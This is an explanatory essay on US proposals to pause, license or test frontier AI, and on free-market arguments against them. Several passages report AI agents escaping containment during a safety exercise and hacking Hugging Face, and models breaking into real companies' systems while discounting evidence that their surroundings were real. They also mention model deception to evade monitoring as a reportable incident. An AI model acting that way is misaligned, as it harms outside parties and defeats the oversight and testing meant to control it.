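# Arguments against licensing or pausing AI development, and the coalitions on each side

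## What would it mean to pause or license AI development?

Proposals to pause or license AI development would give governments the power to stop companies from building or releasing the most capable AI systems before those systems have done any harm. They became a serious political demand in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most of the debate has been in the United States. Campaigners, some lawmakers and some AI companies support some version of them. Free-market and libertarian groups lead the opposition, alongside investors, technology companies and the Trump administration.

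The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer needs a data centre, a building full of specialised chips. The developer uses the chips to train the model, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, over weeks or months until the model can write, program and reason usefully. The developer then releases the model by selling access to it or, if it is an open-weight model, by letting anyone download the parameters and run it.

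A government can step in at any of these stages, and American politicians have used "pause" loosely to cover several of them. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders's office called a halt to data-centre building "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), although the bill would not limit training. In the stricter sense, a pause is a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability or computing power. Companies can agree to a pause, or a law can impose one, in which case it is a moratorium. Licensing forbids building or releasing a model until a public authority, or a body that authority recognises, has approved it.

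### A scale of strictness

Both ideas sit towards the strict end of a longer scale.

| Measure | What the company must do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | Publish its safety plans, report serious incidents | Nobody before release; the state can penalise it later for silence or lies |
| Registration | Tell an authority what it is building | Nobody, once it has registered |
| Mandatory testing | Let an agency or outside evaluator examine the model | The agency, if the company skips the test; in some versions, also if the model does badly |
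| Licensing | Win approval before building, before releasing, or both | The licensing authority, simply by not saying yes |
| Temporary pause | Stop work above a set level | The government, until a date arrives or a condition is met |
| Permanent ban | Never build the system | Regulators and courts, unless the legislature repeals the ban |

California and New York already have transparency rules for frontier models. Rules of this kind mainly require developers to report serious incidents, so much depends on which incidents count. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, lists theft of a model's parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of the model, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring. The bill also fits one or two rows further down the table. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight,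 National Transparency, Independent Evaluation* (2026) records that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 with a testing requirement.

Registration is usually combined with other requirements. The authority uses it to learn who is building what, which it would need to know anyway to run any testing or licensing scheme.

Proposals for mandatory testing vary in strength. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the Energy Department would run a testing programme for any system trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. A developer that did not comply could not release the system, and would be fined at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency at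 least 21 days' access to a frontier model, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, by the law firm King & Spalding. The firm contrasted this with the existing federal arrangement, which is voluntary.

The biggest step on the scale is from testing to licensing, because it reverses what happens when the authority does nothing. A company that has met its testing duties can release its model while officials are still deliberating, but a company that needs a licence must wait for their approval. An understaffed, slow or hostile agency is therefore a nuisance under a testing rule, but it effectively prohibits release under a licensing rule. A pause is stricter still, since no single company can get an exemption by showing that its own model is safe.

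Lawmakers have so far favored milder measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared state and international rules up to June 2026. It found that the most demanding American state bills had gained little support, while modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practices had become law.

### The first proposals, in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute in March 2023, brought the demand for a pause to a wide public. More than 1,000 business leaders and scientists signed it, among them Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier in March. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all key developers. If the laboratories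 did not agree to it quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". Senator Bernie Sanders later copied the letter's central passage into the findings of a U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

The laboratories did not stop training, although the request was narrow in some ways. It covered only training, so GPT-4 could stay on sale, and it set a minimum length for the pause. But the signatories did not say how to measure whether a system would be "more powerful" than GPT-4 before it was trained. For this or a similar reason, later proposals mostly used compute thresholds, since a developer can count operations before training begins.

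Two months later, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing to a Senate subcommittee. He said the government should create a new agency to license AI work above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley, its senior Republican, published an outline for a similar law in September. An independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to register information about its models, test them before release, manage their risks and report incidents, and the body could audit it. The outline never became law, and the testing programme in the two senators' 2025 bill is a milder measure.

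By 2026 the proposals were detailed enough to compare clause by clause, which is easier to do with a hypothetical developer. Suppose that a company called Acme earns $800 million a year from AI. It has just trained a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations and wants to release it next month. It is also halfway through building a 150-megawatt data centre, where it plans to train a successor with ten times the computing power. The finished model would fall below the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, and the successor would exceed it.

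### Amodei's testing proposal

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for the United States to regulate frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. He had previously favoured transparency rules, reasoning that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so an early law might have imposed pointless duties on companies and missed the real risks. Opponents of regulation make a similar argument. Amodei wrote that he changed his position because the evidence had changed. His chief example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose abilities had shown that AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks.

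A framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay covers only developers that meet both a technical test and a financial one. A developer must develop models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and it must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the technical test alone would cover developers of models from that year, and the financial test does more to limit which developers are covered.

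Covered developers would have to test for four kinds of danger:

- help with biological weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of human control over an AI system
- automated research that could speed up any of the other three

Developers would have to publish a safety framework and certify each year that they had followed it. They would also issue a report on their overall risks at least every six months, publish a "system card" of test results with each significantly more capable model, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect their models' parameters against theft. Within six months after the law passed, each developer would have to hire a qualified outside evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models, and publish its own view. Anthropic expected that companies would shop around for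 a lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random.

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework differ slightly on the power to block a release. Amodei wrote that the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Anthropic's framework sets out a range of options and allows that policymakers could start with a lighter version. Under the fullest version, an agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with safeguards running. The agency could then seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further covered models until it had fixed the problems, and in extreme cases restrict a model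 already in use.

Several limits could guard against abuse of these powers. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, with a fast track or a temporary order for emergencies. It could act only on the listed violations, not on its own opinion of how dangerous a model was. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in expedited court review. These limits are also options, and a legislature could enact the powers without adopting all of them.

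The aviation comparison makes the scheme sound more like licensing than it is. A regulator must certify an airliner's design before the plane can carry passengers. Under the framework, a developer could sell a model without government approval, and the evaluator must review the developer's risk report regularly, but not necessarily before each release. The framework makes testing mandatory and includes a power to recall models. Even so, Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, judged that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington.

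Acme would meet both criteria. It could still release its new model next month if it had run the tests and published the system card. But if the evaluator concluded, for example, that the model gave real help to someone building a biological weapon despite Acme's filters, the agency could ask a court to fine Acme or to hold back the successor until Acme fixed the problem. None of these rules would apply to a rival with an identical model, $50 million in revenue and a research budget of $300 million.

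### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a much stricter bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Their announcement cited a July incident in which, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Sanders and Casar also presented the pause as a way to hold companies to their promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office quoted commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models advanced faster than their safeguards.

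The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system, and each applies to a different set of models.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the ban covers "artificial superintelligence", defined as either a system that outdoes human thinking in "most domains or tasks" or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. The threshold was lower in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, which covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The industry usually calls a system that merely matches people artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and Axios reported that OpenAI's president had said a model released that day might qualify.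 The 3 September wording might therefore have covered products already on the market. The later wording probably covers less, though "most domains or tasks" still leaves a court to decide which tasks to count and which humans to compare.

Another clause may be broader than the definition. Roll Call, in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), reported that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' section-by-section summary, described self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for. If Roll Call's reading is right, a model could be illegal merely for being able to deceive people, whereas Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act treat some actual deception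 by a model as an incident for the developer to report.

The pause would apply to "advanced AI systems", which Stan reported as those trained using 10²⁵ operations or more. It would begin at once and end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and how quickly the department hired staff and wrote its rules. An administration that disliked either AI or the department could prolong the pause for years.

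After the pause, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. An individual who broke the pause or the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the prison terms for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explained as forced dissolution and the loss of its charter. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

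Both of Acme's models exceed the bill's threshold, so Acme would have to halt work on the successor on the day the bill became law. It probably could not release the finished model either, since approval would have to come from a department that did not yet exist. Its small rival, which Anthropic's scheme would not cover, would also have to stop, because the threshold as reported has no revenue test. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and a hospital using a modest image-reading system would be unaffected.

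### The data-centre moratorium

The bill that Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, as his partner in the House, would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an "artificial intelligence data center" from the day of enactment. It would not restrict AI models themselves. A site of any size qualifies if it is used to develop or run AI models at scale. A site also qualifies if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling, even if nobody has yet used it for AI.

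The halt has no end date, and no official could lift it. Congress would have to pass one or more further laws and state expressly in them that the moratorium was over. Those laws would have to provide for:

- federal review and approval of AI products before release
- policies to prevent job losses from AI and to share the wealth it generates
- data centres that raise nobody's electricity bill and do no harm to the climate or environment
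- a local right to refuse a data centre, no subsidies, and union jobs

The first condition is itself a licensing rule, and it is broader than the one in the superintelligence bill, since it refers to "artificial intelligence products" with no compute threshold. The moratorium's sponsors would use it as leverage, holding up construction until Congress adopted licensing together with a programme on labour, energy and the environment. Anyone who wanted only safer models would have to accept the whole package or persuade Congress to repeal the moratorium by an ordinary vote.

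The bill would also require the Commerce Secretary to forbid exports of chips and computers for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Given the length of the list, the ban would very likely cover every country at first. Domestic enforcement looks weaker. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but the Senate text sets no fine or prison term.

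Acme could release its finished model next month without permission. It could also train the successor if it found enough chips in existing data centres. Its own half-built site would stand idle, and the rent for existing capacity would presumably rise as every other developer competed for it. The bill does not define "upgrading", so it is unclear whether Acme could replace worn-out servers with faster ones.

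### Why one objection does not fit all

Because of these differences, each argument applies to some proposals more than others. The complaint that no regulator can tell in advance which models are dangerous applies directly to charters from a Department of Artificial Intelligence and to Anthropic's evaluators. It hardly applies to the data-centre moratorium, which an inspector could enforce by checking for construction. The fear of falling behind China is a serious objection to a domestic pause with no end date, but a 21-day inspection by the National Security Agency would delay an American developer by three weeks at most if it ran alongside the final preparations for release. The worry that rules crush small companies has much more force against a threshold based on compute alone than against one that exempts firms earning less than $500 million and spending less than $1 billion on research.

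Defences of one proposal also don't carry over to another. Amodei's proposed court review and his list of four risks address some of the fears that an agency would abuse its power. Neither reassures a critic of the Sanders-Casar bill, under which a company could lose its right to exist for misjudging the meaning of "most domains or tasks".

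## Why do free-market thinkers put the burden of proof on the regulator?

Licensing makes a company wait to sell its model for as long as officials are unsure about it. Under ordinary American law, the company can sell the model, and anyone who wants to stop the sale must produce evidence of harm. Free-market thinkers want to keep the burden of proof on the objector. Their reasons predate AI and come from economics and from arguments about chemicals and nuclear power.

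In the usual American example of the opposite arrangement, a drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Even some officials in the Republican Trump administration wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", according to *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article.

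### Two defaults

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has spent decades arguing against applying the precautionary principle to digital technology. As he describes it in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front, the principle requires innovators to hold back until they can prove that their work will cause no harm. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he called this the "mother, may I" approach. He favours permissionless innovation, under which the law would generally allow people to experiment with new technologies and business models.

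The precautionary principle has stronger and weaker versions. A conference in Wisconsin issued the best-known one, the Wingspread Statement, in January 1998. The signatories wanted precautions against threats to health or the environment even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposed the activity. San Francisco adopted a milder version in 2003, which Wildavsky and Wildavsky quote and criticise in *Risk and Safety*. It bars the city from postponing protective measures solely because the science is uncertain. A transparency rule for AI would satisfy San Francisco's version, while licensing follows the Wingspread one. Thierer's criticism therefore has most force against licences and pauses.

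### Hayek on knowledge

The argument about knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which opposed central economic planning. A planner would need to know what every mine, factory and household could produce and what it wanted. Hayek argued that nobody could collect all this knowledge, because so much of it concerned local and passing circumstances. A market can use the knowledge without anyone collecting it in one place. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of people start using less of it without knowing why the price rose.

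The same reasoning applies to inventions. A licensing official has to judge a model before its users have discovered most of what it is good for, so the official must weigh the dangers people have already imagined without knowing most of the benefits.

Hayek's argument is weaker when applied to danger. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they know the most about what those models can do, so a government can order them to share that knowledge. Whether anyone's tests can detect the danger is a separate question. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek also accepted some rules made in advance, such as laws that banned certain poisons or required special precautions in using them.

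### Wildavsky on safety

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, built a theory of safety on a similar point. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) opens with two approaches to managing risk: "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*).

Trial without error depends on anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it. As Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain, officials must then know what will go wrong, how likely it is, and which remedy will work without making things worse. Aaron Wildavsky thought they seldom know enough. He usually preferred resilience, which meant learning from harm and recovering from it. A resilient society builds up resources that help in almost any emergency, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and capable organisations. A flood wall is no help in an epidemic, but a rich country with good laboratories and spare hospital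 beds can respond to one that nobody predicted.

He also thought that forbidding errors could stop safety from improving. According to a profile by Contemporary Thinkers, he observed that most improvements in medicine and manufacturing had come from trial and error. If a government makes everyone follow the safest known practice, nobody can try a safer one. And if it bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may switch to a substitute they know much less about.

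After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) wrote a letter to the journal *American Scientist*, titled *Trial Without Error*, denying that the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

Much of the evidence for his view concerns wealth. Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate by the writer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. If that is right, an expensive safety rule can kill people by making them poorer. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* adopts Wildavsky's test that safety rules "must save more people than they kill".

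The two Wildavskys also point to the long fall in American death rates, from about 1,622 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003. This is weaker evidence, because anticipation also contributed to the fall. Typhoid killed about 27 in every 100,000 Americans a year at the start of that period and almost none by the late 1940s, in large part because cities began to filter and chlorinate their water.

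### The argument step by step

Put together, the case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can foresee most of the benefits and harms of a new technology.
2. People discover them by using the technology, and they fix what goes wrong.
3. A rule that requires permission first prevents some of this learning, and society pays in inventions and safety improvements that never appear.
4. Errors are usually small enough to survive and correct, and courts and regulators can deal with them afterwards.
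5. The law should therefore allow new technology by default, and anyone who wants to restrict it should have to show that it is an exception.

Thierer allows exceptions. In his Technology Liberation Front essay, he reserved the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". He thought autonomous weapons met this test and some police profiling software might.

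If the word "or" means that one item on the list is enough, a model with a small chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe would qualify, but it might not if the harm must also be probable and tangible. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's position in the more demanding way, saying that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat".

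### Applying it to AI

Thierer's main precedent is the history of computing. *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (Thierer, 2023) contrasts computing, which was "born free", with broadcasting and telephony, where American companies needed licences. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates launched their products without asking any agency, and general consumer law and the courts dealt with whatever went wrong. The contrast is decent evidence that requiring permission slows invention, but it provides little evidence about safety, since a faulty word processor in 1985 could do little damage.

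Thierer also expects most AI failures to be mundane and hard to foresee, because developers constantly change their systems. Rules written in advance would restrict some things that never become problems and miss harms that nobody thought of. They would also go out of date. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the federal government had never updated 68 per cent of its regulations. When the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in 2023, he wrote on the Technology Liberation Front blog that the mood was a "technopanic".

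Jennifer Huddleston, who works on technology policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, told the business news site PYMNTS (2023) that innovators in the European Union tend to need a sort of permission from government before they start, whereas the United States has generally done the opposite. She still held this view in the autumn of 2026, when she wrote in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (Huddleston, 2026) that people had already found better ways to balance the risks "without shutting down innovation".

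Her colleague Juan Londoño applied the case for trial and error to that summer's accidents. Sanders had written to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to ask for a pause, citing tests in which AI models had broken into real companies' systems. Londoño (2026) replied in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* that in Anthropic's and Meta's cases the testers had mistakenly given the models internet access, so the fault lay with people. He took OpenAI's case, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, more seriously, but he wanted evaluators to treat it as a "blueprint for improving testing environments" rather than a reason to stop development.

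The accidents partly support him, since the damage was limited, the companies investigated, and other testers can now avoid the same mistakes. But he was probably too quick to clear the models of blame. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* judged its own models' behaviour misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Human error is not a very reassuring explanation anyway, because people will also set up future tests and could make mistakes again.

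### What they would do instead of licensing

The free-market alternative consists mostly of existing law. Thierer, Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution argued in *Stop the AI Pause* (R Street Institute, 2023) that governments could develop new tools as "actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". Thierer described the existing tools at length in an R Street study, *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

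The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about what an AI product does. Other agencies can have dangerous cars, medical devices and consumer goods recalled. Civil rights and credit laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision, so a bank whose model rejects applicants because of their race is already breaking the law. Anyone injured by a product can sue for negligence, defective design or failure to warn, and the risk of paying damages gives companies a reason to be careful. Insurers also put pressure on companies, and Thierer cites reporting that their demands had pushed many organisations to improve their defences against ransomware.

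These rules mostly apply to particular uses of AI rather than to the model itself. The same model might write a wedding speech and screen job applicants, but employment law would apply only to the screening. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun defended this approach at an April 2023 event that the Technology Liberation Front recommended to its readers. They accepted that governments would need to deal with specific risks from specific applications, but thought that stopping development of the underlying technology would be a serious mistake.

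Voluntary standards would fill some of the gaps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published a risk management framework for AI in January 2023, and professional bodies such as the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers also write standards. Companies can also appoint ethics boards, with mixed results. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced a Taser-equipped drone against its ethics board's advice. Nine board members resigned, and Axon halted the project. Google closed an outside advisory council in 2019, less than a week after launching it, because of protests about some of its members. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discussed two common worries about relying on softer rules, which are that they could allow a race to the bottom and that they may not be enough when the risk is catastrophic.

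This approach therefore relies heavily on liability, about which Thierer is ambivalent. He is confident that the courts will extend liability to AI, but worries that it could become too heavy a burden in a country as litigious as the United States. If legislators limited liability for that reason, they would weaken the main substitute for licensing.

### A faulty self-driving car under each system

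Suppose a new self-driving car sometimes fails to stop at an unusual kind of junction. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration faced a similar choice in September 2016, when it said it was considering "a pre-market approval approach" for highly automated vehicles and suggested aircraft certification as a possible model.

With pre-market approval, the manufacturer could not sell the car until the agency had assessed its safety and approved it. If testers found the fault, nobody would get hurt. If the junction was too rare to appear in the tests, the agency would approve the car with the fault still in it. Either way, the public would have to wait. The highway agency noted that aircraft certification typically takes three to five years, and that the Boeing 787 took eight years and an estimated 200,000 hours of staff time. While they waited, people would go on driving themselves,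 and some would die in crashes that the new cars could have prevented.

Under Thierer's preferred system, the manufacturer would start selling immediately. The fault would come to light once enough cars had driven through the junction, and by then it might have injured or killed someone. The agency would investigate and seek a recall, the manufacturer would correct the software, and the victims or their families would sue. Insurers would probably charge the company more until its record improved.

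The Transportation Department quietly dropped the idea of pre-market approval and relied on guidance and recalls. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 362,000 cars over their "Full Self-Driving" software and fixed the software with an over-the-air update.

Early release saves lives in this example if the new cars are safer than human drivers. The R Street Institute study relies on most experts' view that automated cars could make roads safer. If a particular model is more dangerous than a human driver, delay saves lives instead. Either mistake can be corrected, because crashes happen one at a time, where police and insurers can see them, and the manufacturer can update every car it has sold.

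### When nobody can correct the error

Suppose that Acme's finished model can help someone make a biological weapon. Acme can switch the model off at the first warning if it sells access online, but nobody can recall the copies if Acme has released it as an open-weight model. If the first sign of trouble is an epidemic, even an immediate shutdown comes too late for the people already infected.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general form of this objection in 2002. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, quotes his conclusion that our approach to extinction risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". People can't learn from a mistake that no one survives. The record of past technologies is not very reassuring either. *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that the most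 important technological risks may not have shown their effects yet.

Liability fails even for disasters far short of extinction if the damages exceed what the company can pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by the legal economist Steven Shavell. Suppose Acme is worth $2 billion, and a $50 million safeguard would halve the chance of its model causing a $100 billion disaster, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard would prevent an expected loss to society of $500 million. But Acme can lose at most $2 billion, so the safeguard is worth only $10 million to the company, which will not buy it if it cares only about profit. Larger damages would make no difference, since Acme could not pay them.

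### The free-market answers

One answer is that catastrophe is too speculative to base policy on. Thierer complains that people use the word "existential" too loosely, and argues that trying to avoid all risk is itself the greatest risk. He also points out that Bostrom thought a halt to technological development would require ending nearly all invention everywhere. This helps Thierer's case less than it seems to, because Bostrom went on to propose slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and the Sanders-Casar bill would stop only advanced AI.

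In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute raises a more general objection, warning against "Pascal's mugging". In this puzzle, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens an unimaginably large harm if you refuse. You hardly believe the threat, but if the harm is large enough, even a tiny probability makes the expected loss greater than the value of your wallet. Anyone who reasons like this will give in to whoever tells the most frightening story. The objection is sound if the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny. Supporters of a pause mostly deny that it is, so the objection does not settle the matter without an estimate of the odds.

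Some of the doubters are not free-market thinkers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it as a separate, highly autonomous species. If they are right, AI's failures should look more like a faulty car than an epidemic.

Insurance is a partial answer to the judgment-proof problem. An insurer with far more money than Acme would have good reason to inspect Acme's safeguards, and could charge Acme less for buying the $50 million one. But insurers can fail too, and they find it hard to price a disaster that has never happened. Nuclear power ran into this difficulty in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only part of the possible damage from a reactor accident. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability and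 had the government share the cost. Acme might also choose not to buy insurance. A law could require it to, but then an insurer could block a release by refusing cover, which is close to private licensing.

The third answer is to write narrow rules for demonstrated dangers. Thierer accepts that autonomous weapons may need "some degree" of precaution, and he accepts limits on nuclear and chemical technology even outside the military. The same reasoning could justify controls on a model with a clearly demonstrated ability to help build a biological weapon, but not a pause on every model above a compute threshold, because most of those models would have shown no such ability.

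The dispute is therefore about the fourth premise, that people can survive and correct the errors. A supporter of licensing can agree with Hayek and Wildavsky about how little officials know and still reject their conclusion for frontier models. Wildavsky saw that his theory depended on this premise. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". They added that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, and that a society could use up its resources guarding against ones that never come.

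The Hugging Face break-in does not show which case frontier AI belongs to. The companies contained it and learned from it, as Wildavsky would have expected. But Londoño also notes that the agents got in through weaknesses the testers had thought no model could exploit.

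## Can a regulator tell in advance which AI models are dangerous?

OpenAI's testers misjudged what their own company's agents could do. A licensing agency would have to make the same kind of judgement from outside, before release, about every model the law covered. Critics expect it to fail, arguing that a model's danger depends on how people use it, that computing power is a poor measure of ability, that tests can miss things, and that government agencies are slow and short of staff. Someone who shares all of Amodei's fears could still oppose licensing for these reasons alone.

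### Danger depends on use

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone can design a safety test for a general-purpose model the way a road-safety agency designs a crash test. The agency can design its test because it knows how cars crash. Developers train general-purpose models on broad patterns in text or images rather than for one job, so a regulator would have to set a standard without knowing what the product was for.

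In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar conclusion about misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way of distinguishing a customer who is advertising shoes from one who is stealing passwords. They would therefore put the defences downstream, in email filters and web browsers, where the fraud is easier to recognise.

Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026) that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't and shouldn't do it alone. A few months earlier, in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026), Howell had urged AI leaders to look for solutions within their own companies before turning to politicians. The two positions are compatible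 if developers control their own pace while banks and hospitals are responsible for how they use the models.

This seems right for most harms. Whether a model discriminates against loan applicants depends largely on how a bank uses it, so a test before release would reveal little. The argument is much weaker for an ability that would be dangerous in the hands of any malicious user, such as breaking into well-defended computers.

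Biological weapons are the disputed case. In 2023, researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had, within an hour, given students without scientific training pointers towards causing a pandemic. Guha and colleagues wrote that browsing Wikipedia yielded substantially similar pointers, and suggested that governments might do better to control laboratories and raw materials. Their comparison is a poor guide to the models of 2026, which are far more capable. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, OpenAI judged in August 2026 that its unreleased Astra model posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. OpenAI could judge this without knowing who the customers would be.

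A regulator therefore can't test for every misuse, but it might be able to test for a short list of abilities, as Anthropic's framework proposes.

### Compute thresholds

Any such scheme needs a rule for deciding which models to examine. Most proposals use a compute threshold, partly because very large training runs are hard to hide. They take place in big data centres, whose owners can see how much computing power a customer is using.

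The cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. In June 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor published an early and influential case against licensing, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They noted that the cost of training an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then one of the most capable open-weight language models, was trained on 384 chips for 60 days, which they estimated cost under $1 million. They argued that criminals would ignore a licensing law, and that more of them could afford to train such models as costs fell. To catch them, governments would need increasingly intrusive surveillance of data centres and unprecedented international cooperation. They thought licensing could at most delay the problem by a few years.

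The 44-fold fall in seven years is equivalent to halving about every 15 months. If the number of operations needed for a given ability fell at the same rate, a model that only just crossed the 10²⁶ threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would, by this rough estimate, have an equally able successor below 10²⁵ a little over four years later. That successor would also escape the stricter Sanders-Casar threshold.

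A threshold can also miss models for reasons unrelated to cost. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a developer or customer can change a model's abilities after the main training run by training it a little further or connecting it to other software. Neither step has to add much to the count. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* (2023) called licensing especially insufficient if it covered only models above a certain scale.

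A compute threshold can just as easily be too broad. One set at 10²⁵ operations covers even GPT-4, whose dangers are fairly well understood after years of use.

How much these errors matter depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. Under Anthropic's framework, its developer has to run tests and publish documents, so including a harmless model wastes some money. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the developer has to stop work. A threshold is a defensible and easy way to choose which models to examine more closely, but a bad way to decide which ones are dangerous.

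Even a delay of a few years has some value, because software companies could use the time to fix the weaknesses that a new model would exploit. Supporters of a temporary pause ask for little more than such a delay.

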